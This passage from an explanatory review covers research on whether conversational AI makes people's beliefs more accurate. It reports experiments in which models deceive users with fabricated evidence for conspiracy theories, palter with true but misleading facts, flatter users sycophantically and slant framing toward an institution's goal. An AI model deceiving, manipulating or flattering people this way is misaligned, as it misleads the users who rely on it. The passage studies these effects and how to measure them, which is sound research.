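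Some people's beliefs changed far more than the average. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, one person in Study 2 went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads chemtrails, chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control behaviour.

The similarity of the two averages is slightly uncertain because the studies had no control group. Costello and colleagues left one out because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else. The studies can still show that the AI moved people both ways, but any general drift in belief would distort the comparison by adding to one effect and subtracting from the other. In *Just the Facts*, the control group's belief fell by 1.4 points. If the same drift occurred here, the AI raised belief by 15.0 points and lowered it by only 10.7. But people in that experiment started out as believers, so people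 who are unsure may not drift the same way.

Very large changes in belief were more common toward the truth. In Study 1, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of people who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. Some of the difference could arise because more people probably had room to fall 40 points than to rise 40. Participants had to start at 40 or above to fall that far and at 60 or below to rise that far, and the average start was 55.

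Study 4 repeated the comparison with 1,272 people and four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The table shows the results for three of these models and for the earlier studies.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change in belief when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safety training removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
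| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Claude moved people further towards the theories, and Gemini moved them further away. These opposing differences show no sign of a general truth advantage among people who are unsure, which is what the analysis by Jones and colleagues would predict.

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, behaved differently. When the prompt told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in that group fell by 14.0 points. A user of GPT-5.2 would therefore tend to end up closer to the truth whichever side the prompt asked for. This practical advantage for the truth comes from what the model was willing to argue. It isn't evidence that listeners are harder to mislead, and a person determined to mislead them could pick a different model. In Study 3, requiring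 GPT-4o to argue truthfully also weakened its case for the theories.

### Corrections and public posts

For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory then read that the AI might have used false information, and they talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The person who had become 99% sure about chemtrails went down to 10%.

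An accuracy-conditioned metric applied at the end of the whole session would therefore give these participants a gain of 5.8 points, about half the 12.1 points gained by people who heard the case against the theory from the start. The correction was also close to ideal. It came immediately, it included an admission that the first AI had been trying to mislead, and the second AI had the full transcript. Someone misled in ordinary life would rarely get any of this.

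In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory changed what people would post much more than hearing the case for it. After hearing the case against, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After hearing the case for, the share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though both increases could be due to chance, and did not clearly change with Gemini.

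The difference remained among people whose private belief had not moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about claims they might have to defend in public. The posts were hypothetical, but if real posting works the same way, a score based only on private belief would overstate how far AI-made falsehoods spread.

People's opinion of the AI is a poor guide to whether it informed them. In Studies 1 and 2, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. The paper reports the opposite for conversations pooled from all four studies, so the direction of the effect is unclear. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the AI was right or wrong, while frequent users changed theirs somewhat less.

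### When nobody tells the AI to persuade

Most people who use a chatbot to learn something use one that hasn't been instructed to mislead them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which about 13% of eligible UK voters had used chatbots for political information around the 2024 election. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,147 people rated 16 statements, half of them true, on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, then rated all the statements again. The two topics they didn't research served as a comparison.

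Doing research with a chatbot raised people's belief in true statements and lowered their belief in false ones about as much as doing it with a search engine. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, describes the gains from chatbots and search as almost exactly equal. The estimates are close, but the margin of error is wide. On the scale of the statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26, and chatbots differed from search by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that range. Chatbots could have been anywhere from about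 a third less helpful than search to about 50% more helpful. The study rules out a much larger disadvantage for chatbots, but it doesn't establish that the two are equivalent.

Two other studies had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had people look into US crime rates and vaccine safety. Those who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, and about as much as those who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters a chatbot built on the official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures. These voters were better at answering in-depth questions and less overconfident than those who used an ordinary digital guide.

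In a further experiment, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction changed how much people's accuracy improved. This doesn't necessarily contradict the persuasion studies, because a randomly chosen view will sometimes be closer to the truth and sometimes further from it, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. To find out, the researchers would have to score the cases in which the AI's side was right separately from those in which it was wrong, as Liu and colleagues did.

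### An agreeable AI and a hidden rule

An AI can also keep people from the truth without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a classic puzzle in which people see three numbers, such as 2-4-6, and guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from seeing 8-10-12, which fits both rules. Seeing 2-8-14 would show them that their guess was too narrow.

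In each of three rounds, the experiment's 557 participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and saw a new example from the chatbot. With an ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the chatbot showed random examples that fitted the rule. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with random examples. The ordinary chatbot's results were close to those of a version that deliberately chose examples to confirm each guess (8.4% found the rule, and confidence rose by 9.5 points).

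Batista and Griffiths explain this with a model of an ideal reasoner, who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule but wrongly assumes that the examples are a fair sample. Write p(h) for the reasoner's belief in a rule h. They state one rule, h*, and the chatbot shows an example d that fits it. If people state each rule as often as their degree of belief in it, then the overall chance of seeing d is

Σ p(d | h*) · p(h*)

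summed over all the rules they might state. This is exactly how likely they already thought d was. On average, evidence that arrives just as often as expected changes nothing, so the average belief in every rule, including the true one, stays where it was. Any one person, though, keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and becomes surer of it.

Whether a chatbot's influence counts as harmful can depend on the choice of score. Suppose 100 people each give the true rule a probability of 20%. After a long talk with an agreeable chatbot, 20 are certain of the true rule and 80 are certain of a wrong one. The average distance from the truth is 0.80 before and after, so the accuracy gain on that score is zero. But the average squared error rises from 0.64 to 0.80, because squaring gives more weight to the large errors of the 80 people who are now certain of a wrong rule.

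The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it shows what people missed compared with random examples, but not that the ordinary chatbot left them worse off than before. Another limit is that 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose examples confirmed their guesses. The puzzle is also abstract, with nothing at stake. The puzzle and the political research task may have produced different results because a chatbot can give users facts about immigration or climate change that they have never heard. In the puzzle, it could help only by choosing examples, and those followed the user's guess.

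### From instructed persuasion to everyday use

Experiments that tell an AI to argue for falsehoods measure what could happen if someone deployed it for that purpose. For everyday use, there is a missing quantity, which is how often the AI is wrong. If it is right in a share a of cases, then

average accuracy gain = a · G − (1 − a) · L

where G is the average gain when the AI is right and L is the average loss when it is wrong. With the quiz figures for Claude, G is 12.2 points and L is 15.1, so the two sides balance when a is about 55%. An AI that was right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by about 9.5 points. Over this range, the AI's reliability matters much more than whether G is somewhat larger or smaller than L.

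Some experiments measure only G. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) gave an AI the correct verdict on political statements and had it write messages tailored to each reader. People who saw these messages alongside other participants' answers moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for those who saw only the answers. This is evidence that a well-informed AI helps, but it doesn't show how far the same AI would move people away from the truth when it is mistaken.

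G may carry over to ordinary use fairly well. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that an AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when they removed its instruction to persuade. L may carry over less well, because it depends on what people expect from the AI. Quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful, and about half of it was. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning that chatbots can have persuasive aims and present information selectively cut attitude change by about half. People who normally get good answers from a chatbot, and have had no such warning, may be easier to mislead than the quiz takers were. The warning could also reduce G. Orchinik and Rand tested it on contested political topics and did not measure whether attitudes moved toward the truth, so it is not known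 whether people who read it would also resist accurate corrections.

Honest errors also differ from deliberate ones. Claude had the right answers to the factual quiz questions and argued against some of them, including ones that most people knew. A chatbot trying to help will more often be wrong about obscure or difficult matters, where the user is least able to notice. That would make L larger. But it may also admit that it is unsure, which a persuader has no reason to do. Measuring L for everyday use would require letting an AI answer real questions in its own way, finding the answers it got wrong, and scoring the people who received them.

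## Is it enough that what the AI says is accurate?

Many studies of AI persuasion check whether the AI's statements are true but never measure whether listeners' beliefs became more accurate. Statements are much easier to check because they are all in the transcript, and a second AI can compare thousands of them with web sources, with no need to recruit participants.

The share of an AI's claims that are true predicts accuracy gain well when the claims and the belief are about the same thing. If someone asks whether antibiotics cure colds and believes the AI's accurate "no", their belief moves toward the truth. But an AI that tries to change someone's mind usually gives several facts, and the listener has to judge how well they support a conclusion. That conclusion can be false even if every fact is accurate.

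Averaging accuracy over claims adds to the problem. If an AI makes 11 true claims and then draws a false conclusion from them about the very thing the listener asked, 92% of its claims are still accurate.

### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with opinions on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and taxation, before and after talking to an AI instructed to persuade them. The researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight prompts, most of which described a way of arguing, such as telling stories or giving facts and evidence. They then used one AI to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and another, with web access, to rate each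 claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, the second AI's ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

Of the eight prompts, the one telling the AI to give facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across all the conditions, which also varied the model and its training, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The extra claims may not have caused the added persuasion, because a prompt that asks for facts also changes the kind of argument the AI makes.

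Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50 for accuracy, but the share was lower where the AI was more persuasive. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62% when the model was prompted to give facts and 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the same comparison was 56% to 70% in one experiment and 72% to 82% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

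The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across the experiments were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. By these figures, people in the most persuasive conversations heard roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7. We can't tell from these counts alone whether they ended up better informed.

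The false claims were probably a byproduct of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model to use fabricated information, which didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

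None of this measures the accuracy of people's beliefs. The participants rated political opinions, which have no verified answer, and nobody tested what they believed about the facts afterwards. For example, an AI might have given someone a false figure for hospital waiting times. To find out whether the figure misled that person, the researchers would have had to ask them to estimate waiting times before and after the conversation.

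### Promoting false theories with accurate claims

Costello and colleagues measured both claims and beliefs in their conspiracy experiments. In Study 3, they repeated their test of the standard GPT-4o with 818 new participants, but changed the prompt. Instead of permitting the model to invent evidence, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a conspiracy theory, belief still rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. When it argued against one, belief fell by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

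An automated fact-check rated the claims that supported the AI's side. The table shows the share of those claims it rated false (below 40 out of 100).

| Study and model | AI's side | Claims rated false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o, safety training removed | For the theory | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| 1: GPT-4o, safety training removed | Against | 11.8% | −12.1 |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | For the theory | 22.8% | +11.9 |
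| 2: standard GPT-4o | Against | 4.5% | −12.9 |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | For the theory | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | Against | 4.0% | −11.0 |

Ranking the AIs by the accuracy of their claims would put two of them in the wrong order. The AI that argued against theories in Study 1 made false claims twice as often as the AI that argued for them in Study 3. But about nine in ten of the theories were false, so the Study 1 AI mostly moved people toward the truth, while the Study 3 AI mostly moved them away from it.

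Within each study, too, the accuracy of the claims was a poor guide to harm. In Study 2, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, close to the overall average of 11.9. In Study 1, the figures were 10.7 and 13.6. The accuracy of each conversation wasn't randomised, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

### Changing sides or arguing less well

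The instruction to be accurate reduced the harm in two ways. The model sometimes declined to promote the theory, and when it did promote it, it used weaker arguments. In 14.8% of the conversations where the prompt told it to promote a theory, the model didn't try to, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Few of these seem to have been flat refusals. Costello and colleagues read 60 of them and found that the model had often started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

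In the other conversations, the model promoted the theory, and the effect was 64% of what it had been without the instruction, or a little under 8 points. On these figures, weaker arguments account for about 4 points of the 7-point reduction (from 11.9 to 4.6), and the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory account for about 3. Costello and colleagues instead attribute the reduction largely to the model's failure to comply.

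The split is approximate because the model may have abandoned the theories with the least true evidence behind them, leaving those easiest to support with accurate claims. To allow for this, Costello and colleagues also compared conversations for and against only the theories the model would promote. The case for a theory moved people about 3 points less than the case against, a difference only just distinguishable from chance. If the difference is real, requiring accurate claims gives the truth some advantage even when the model follows its instructions.

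The comparison with Study 2 is also weaker because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and Study 3's participants were about 11 years younger on average. But arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both groups, so the difference between the groups is less likely to explain the result.

### Paltering

Costello and colleagues suggest that the model in Study 3 was paltering, or misleading someone with statements that are each true. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, of whom 9,500 are vaccinated against a disease. In an outbreak, 145 people fall ill, 95 of them vaccinated. An AI tells a resident, "Almost everyone in town had the vaccine, and the outbreak happened anyway. About two thirds of the people who fell ill were vaccinated."

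Both sentences are true, but they falsely suggest that the vaccine doesn't work. In fact, 1% of vaccinated people fell ill (95 out of 9,500), compared with 10% of unvaccinated people (50 out of 500). Most of the patients were vaccinated because most of the town was. If the resident's belief that the vaccine protects people drops from 0.80 to 0.40, the accuracy gain is −0.40, even though a fact-check would find no errors in the AI's statements.

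Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion the claims support. An argument for a conspiracy theory can easily be locally true and globally false, because real events include coincidences, official secrets and mistakes that someone can list without their context.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which classifies misleading output from language models, defines paltering as literally true statements intended to mislead. A language model's intent is hard to establish, and accurate information can mislead people without it. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, one version of the chatbot chose examples that fitted the participant's guess and another chose examples that contradicted it. Both had instructions to show only examples that obeyed the true rule, so an accuracy check would not distinguish them. Among participants who never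 found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming examples and fell by 15.8 points with the contradicting ones.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a similar process. The chatbot in the model gives whichever reply will most increase the user's confidence in what they have just said, whether or not the reply is true. In one example, it can do this by mentioning a severe allergic reaction that happened or by making something up, and fact-checking would catch only what it made up.

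### Checking how the AI presents the facts

A more thorough check of the text could look for slanted presentation as well as false claims. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests 12 models and model settings this way. In each of its 160 scenarios, a person faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, with three facts in favour and three against. The model summarises the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once as an employee of an institution that wants a particular outcome, such as more customers.

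When given the institution's goal, the models still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, almost the same as without it. But they tended to put favourable facts earlier. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the share with the favourable fact first rose by about 11 percentage points on average. The models also described the facts in ways that suited the goal, such as calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900", which keeps the number but makes it sound small. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score for favourable wording rose by 0.20, and it rose for every model.

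Checking only whether the facts were present and correct would have missed nearly all of this. The benchmark probably understates how much a model can leave out, because a response can easily include all six facts, while in an ordinary conversation an AI has far more facts to choose from. The scores also describe only the text, so they don't measure how far a change of order or wording would move a reader's beliefs.

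### What facts contribute to a correction

Paltering uses true facts to lead people to a bad inference. *Just the Facts*, the other set of conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, suggests that facts and inferences both matter when an AI corrects a belief. When the AI argued without evidence and reasoning, it was only about a third as effective. It still called the theory false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and averaged 0.7 specific, checkable claims instead of about 13. When the prompt told the AI to inform people about the evidence, without mentioning persuasion, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version.

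Giving more facts did not clearly help. An AI told to be brief used about half as many words and a third fewer claims than the standard version, yet belief fell by 13.8 points among people who talked to it, at least as much as with the standard version. Across 1,963 conversations in the two experiments, each additional specific claim was associated with almost no change in the amount of correction (95% interval from 0.10 points less to 0.09 points more).

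This looks different from the 0.30 points per claim that Hackenburg and colleagues found for political opinions. The conspiracy conversations may have already contained so many facts that extra ones added little. Or stubborn participants may have drawn more facts out of the AI, which would hide a real benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the second problem by comparing randomly assigned prompts.

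Reasoning was more closely associated with correction. Belief fell by a further 1.5 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of the AI's claims that were logical inferences. One such inference was that a fake moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. The force of that argument depends on how likely so many people are to stay silent, which you can't check by looking up a fact. The evidence that reasoning matters is modest, because the association was no longer clear when the researchers used the number of inferences instead of their share.

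Costello and colleagues sorted these claims by type but did not check whether they were true, so the analysis can't show whether accurate facts corrected people better than inaccurate ones. Some of the drops in belief may not have been corrections. An automated check rated about 70% of the theories in the first experiment as false or mostly false, and 7.5% as plausible or mostly true. In the second experiment, the figures were about 73% and 10%. If those ratings are right, an AI that used true facts to talk someone out of a plausible theory would have made their belief less accurate.

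### False statements that leave people better informed

An AI can also make a false statement that brings someone closer to the truth. Suppose it tells a person with a cold that antibiotics work only on bacteria. A strict fact-checker would mark this simplification false, because some antibiotics, such as metronidazole, also treat certain parasites. But the person's belief that antibiotics will cure their cold falls from 0.60 to 0.10. Since antibiotics don't cure colds, the accuracy gain is +0.50.

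In Study 1, 11.8% of the AI's claims against conspiracy theories were false, yet it still moved most people toward the truth. The falsehoods don't seem to have been necessary, since the AI's case worked about as well in Study 3, where it had to argue accurately. But a developer who trained a model only on accuracy gain would have no reason to remove such falsehoods, as long as people reached the right conclusion.

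False statements can do harm that the main question doesn't measure. The person with the cold now believes that antibiotics never work on parasites, and may distrust a doctor who prescribes metronidazole for a parasitic infection. Researchers could ask about such side beliefs, but they can't ask about every claim in a long conversation. Checking the AI's statements covers the claims that nobody thought to ask about.

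### Using both scores

Reporting the accuracy of people's beliefs as well as the AI's claims can keep a developer from overestimating a safeguard. In the conspiracy experiments, the instruction to be accurate reduced the share of false claims in the case for a theory from 22.8% to 5.9%, a drop of about three quarters. The harm to people's beliefs fell by about 60%, and by only about a third in the conversations where the model still promoted the theory.

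Comparing the two scores also helps a developer decide what to fix. If people end up further from the truth after hearing mostly false claims, the AI's claims need to be more accurate. If they end up further from the truth after hearing mostly true claims, more accuracy won't help much, and the developer should look at what the AI left out and what its arguments implied. If people end up closer to the truth after hearing false claims, the developer should check what else they now believe.

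A developer could check claims across many conversations and measure beliefs in a smaller sample of users. The sample would show whether accurate claims predict accurate beliefs for a given kind of question. Claim checks are also useful where the conclusion has no established answer. Nobody can score a changed opinion on taxation as true or false, but a fact-checker can tell whether the AI gave the right tax rates.

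## Can fact-checkers, human or automated, certify the truth?

Fact-checkers can supply the ground truth for many factual claims. Professionals seldom give opposite verdicts on the same claim, but they often disagree about claims that are partly true. The largest studies of AI persuasion now rely on AI fact-checkers, whose ratings match those of professionals fairly well but may contain the same mistakes as the models they check.

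### How a fact-check becomes a number

Fact-checking organisations first choose which claims to check. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes how PolitiFact, a US organisation that rates political claims, does so. It excludes opinions and looks for statements that contain a verifiable fact, sound wrong or misleading, matter to the public and are likely to spread. Its journalists then compare the claim with the evidence and give it one of six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, or "pants on fire" for a claim that is both false and ridiculous. The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker instead gives one to four "Pinocchios", with one for shading the facts and four for a blatant falsehood.

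Choosing between neighbouring ratings takes judgement. If a report of a plane crash names the wrong type of aircraft, for example, somebody has to decide how much the error matters. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, describes assigning a rating as "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

To score a belief, a researcher then has to turn the rating into y (1 for true, 0 for false), and "half true" has no obvious number. For example, when Donald Trump said as president that he had won awards on environmental protection, the *Post* gave the statement four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact rated it half true because he had received an award for donating land in New York State. Suppose a chatbot raises someone's belief in Trump's statement from 0.40 to 0.70.

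| Verdict used as the ground truth | y | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*: false | 0 | −0.30 |
| PolitiFact: half true, counted as true | 1 | +0.30 |
| PolitiFact: half true, counted as halfway | 0.5 | −0.10 |

The same conversation can count as informing or misleading a person, depending on the certifier and the cut-off between true and false. Counting "half true" as 0.5 confuses a claim that is partly right with one the person is unsure about. Someone who knows exactly which part is right has no good way to show it on the scale.

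*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rumour that members of the US Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. The fact-checking site Snopes rated it false because salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact agreed about the salaries but rated the claim mostly false because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. It is better to split the claim into "Congress raised its members' salaries" and "Congress raised its members' office budgets", because each has a clear answer and a researcher could ask people about both.

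Studies with AI fact-checkers need cut-offs too. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100, while Costello and colleagues counted it as false if it scored below 40. A claim that scored 45 would count as inaccurate in the first study but not as false in the second, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

### How often professionals agree

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by US politicians. Both had rated only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements rated "half true" or "mostly false".

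An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put the overall agreement at a Cohen's κ of 0.52. This statistic allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most of the claims fact-checkers pick are false. Two people who each called a random 90% of claims false would agree 82% of the time, but their κ would be zero. A κ of 0.52 means the two organisations achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Lim's draft called this much too low for social science.

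Lee and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. Using software to match claims, they found 749 that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022. The ratings were identical for 521 (69.6%). They read the other 228 and found only one real contradiction, in which the two organisations disagreed about whom the politician Ben Carson meant when he wrote in a column that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship.

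The two studies differ partly because Lim looked at politicians, who often choose ambiguous words, while Lee and colleagues included rumours of every kind. The studies also counted disagreement differently. Lee and colleagues set aside 98 differences that came from Snopes's finer rating scale, 59 from a difference in focus, 57 where the two claims weren't really the same, and 13 from timing. One timing case involved a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before his heart attack. Snopes rated it unproven, and PolitiFact rated it false three days later.

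Whatever their cause, most of these differences matter for scoring beliefs, because a researcher would get a different label depending on which organisation's ratings they used. Only the 57 mismatched pairs are clearly irrelevant. Without them, the two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of 692 claims, or about 75%. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident that a second organisation would not reverse a verdict, but much less confident that it would give the same rating.

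Markowitz and colleagues found a similar split in ratings of Trump's statements as president. For statements that both PolitiFact and the *Post* had rated for deceptiveness, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.45. The number of Pinocchios the *Post* gave to statements that PolitiFact called half true looked almost random. Markowitz and colleagues still conclude that the two organisations nearly always agree on whether a statement is true or false.

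The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the *Post*'s database contained only statements that it considered false or misleading. Contradictions could mainly appear among the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and one of these was in the database. Some of the other 63 may be missing because the *Post* never checked them. However, a small comparison with other fact-checkers supports the conclusion. Snopes or FactCheck.org had also checked 21 of 100 sampled PolitiFact statements, and there were no contradictions.

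In all of these studies, the organisations had chosen the claims themselves, and they tend to choose claims they can settle. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, instead gave three professional fact-checkers the same 207 news articles, most of which Facebook's algorithms had picked out as potentially misleading or widely shared. The fact-checkers could rate each article true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. On a finer scale of accuracy, the average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62, and it was lower for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69).

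These figures are probably the better guide for studies of AI, because fact-checkers don't select a chatbot's claims either. But a whole article is harder to rate than a single claim, so fact-checkers may agree more often on single claims. Either way, a study needs more than one fact-checker. With three, a researcher can report the results for unanimous verdicts separately and see whether the conclusion depends on the disputed ones.

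### Agreement without truth

*The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013) criticizes fact-checkers for treating a statement containing several facts as if it were one fact, and for rating predictions before the predicted events have happened. It traces these practices to an assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate.

In reply, Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, argued that Uscinski and Butler's own sample was poor because it included examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also treated agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that fact-checkers who shared a political bias would also agree with each other.

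Uscinski is right that agreement can't prove accuracy, since fact-checkers who share a bias can agree on a wrong verdict. But shared bias is a much better explanation for some verdicts than for others. Congressional salaries are public record, so anyone could expose a fact-checker who got them wrong. A verdict on whether a tax cut caused economic growth depends on which studies and assumptions the fact-checker trusts, and fact-checkers with similar politics could easily make the same choices. Uscinski similarly distinguishes verifiable facts from predictions and contestable claims about causes.

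In a later paper, *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) suggest that researchers could study information "disputed by fact-checkers" without calling it false. Researchers would then describe an accuracy gain as movement toward the fact-checkers' verdict. This description is more honest when the verdict is open to dispute, but needlessly cautious for a question such as whether antibiotics cure colds.

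### Crowds and Community Notes

Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 50% of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased. A crowd with equal numbers from each party is harder to accuse of bias, so the researchers asked 1,128 Americans to rate the same 207 articles from the headline and opening sentence alone.

When people could also see who had published each article, the average rating from 8 people correlated at 0.58 with the average rating from the three professionals. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66. Since two professionals' ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other, Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd does as well as a professional.

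That comparison flatters the crowd. An average of three people's ratings contains less noise than one person's, so it is easier to match. If a fourth professional agreed with each of the three as well as they agree with each other, the expected correlation with their average would be

0.62 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.62) ≈ 0.72

A crowd of 22 therefore comes close to one professional but probably falls a little short, which is still impressive for people who did no research. The crowd was also much better at identifying true articles when the professionals had been unanimous than when they had disagreed.

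Crowds are risky certifiers for measuring a chatbot's influence because they are least reliable on widespread misconceptions, where corrections are most useful. If most people thought antibiotics cured colds, a crowd would certify that claim as true, and a chatbot that corrected it would get a negative score.

On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X displays a note only if volunteers whose ratings usually differ agree that it is helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to get its own notes displayed. But contributors choose what to rate, so an organised campaign is much easier than it would be in the study by Allen and colleagues, who assigned articles at random.

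A displayed Community Note can be useful evidence that a post is misleading. The absence of a note is very weak evidence that a post is true, because contributors may not have seen the post, or those who usually disagree may have disagreed about it too. Community Notes could therefore help a researcher find misleading claims, but it can't certify that the remaining posts are true.

### AI fact-checkers

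Hackenburg and colleagues collected 466,769 claims. At ten minutes per claim, one person would need about 39 years of full-time work to check them all, so the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Access to sources makes a large difference. In an early test, *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2024) found that language models checked facts better when they could retrieve relevant information.

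Early AI fact-checks could also mislead people. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines with verdicts from ChatGPT. When ChatGPT labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less.

More recent models agree with professionals much more closely. The most detailed test is in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which studied chatbots that argued for candidates in the US, Canada and Poland. The researchers had Sonar Pro, a web-searching model from Perplexity, rate the 207 articles from the crowd study. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the average of the three professionals, above the 0.72 expected of a fourth professional. Its correlation with each professional separately averaged 0.69, compared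 with 0.62 between two professionals.

They also tested how well the model separated true articles from the rest. Given one article of each kind, it would rate the true one higher 97% of the time if the professionals had been unanimous about both, and 79% if they had not. Articles that the professionals disagreed about were thus also harder for the AI and the crowd to judge.

This is good evidence that the model can stand in for a professional on clear cases, but it has two limits. The articles were several years old, so the model may have found published fact-checks of some of them online, which won't exist for a chatbot's new claims. Lin and colleagues also used a different Perplexity model, Sonar Huge, to rate the chatbots' statements in the US experiment.

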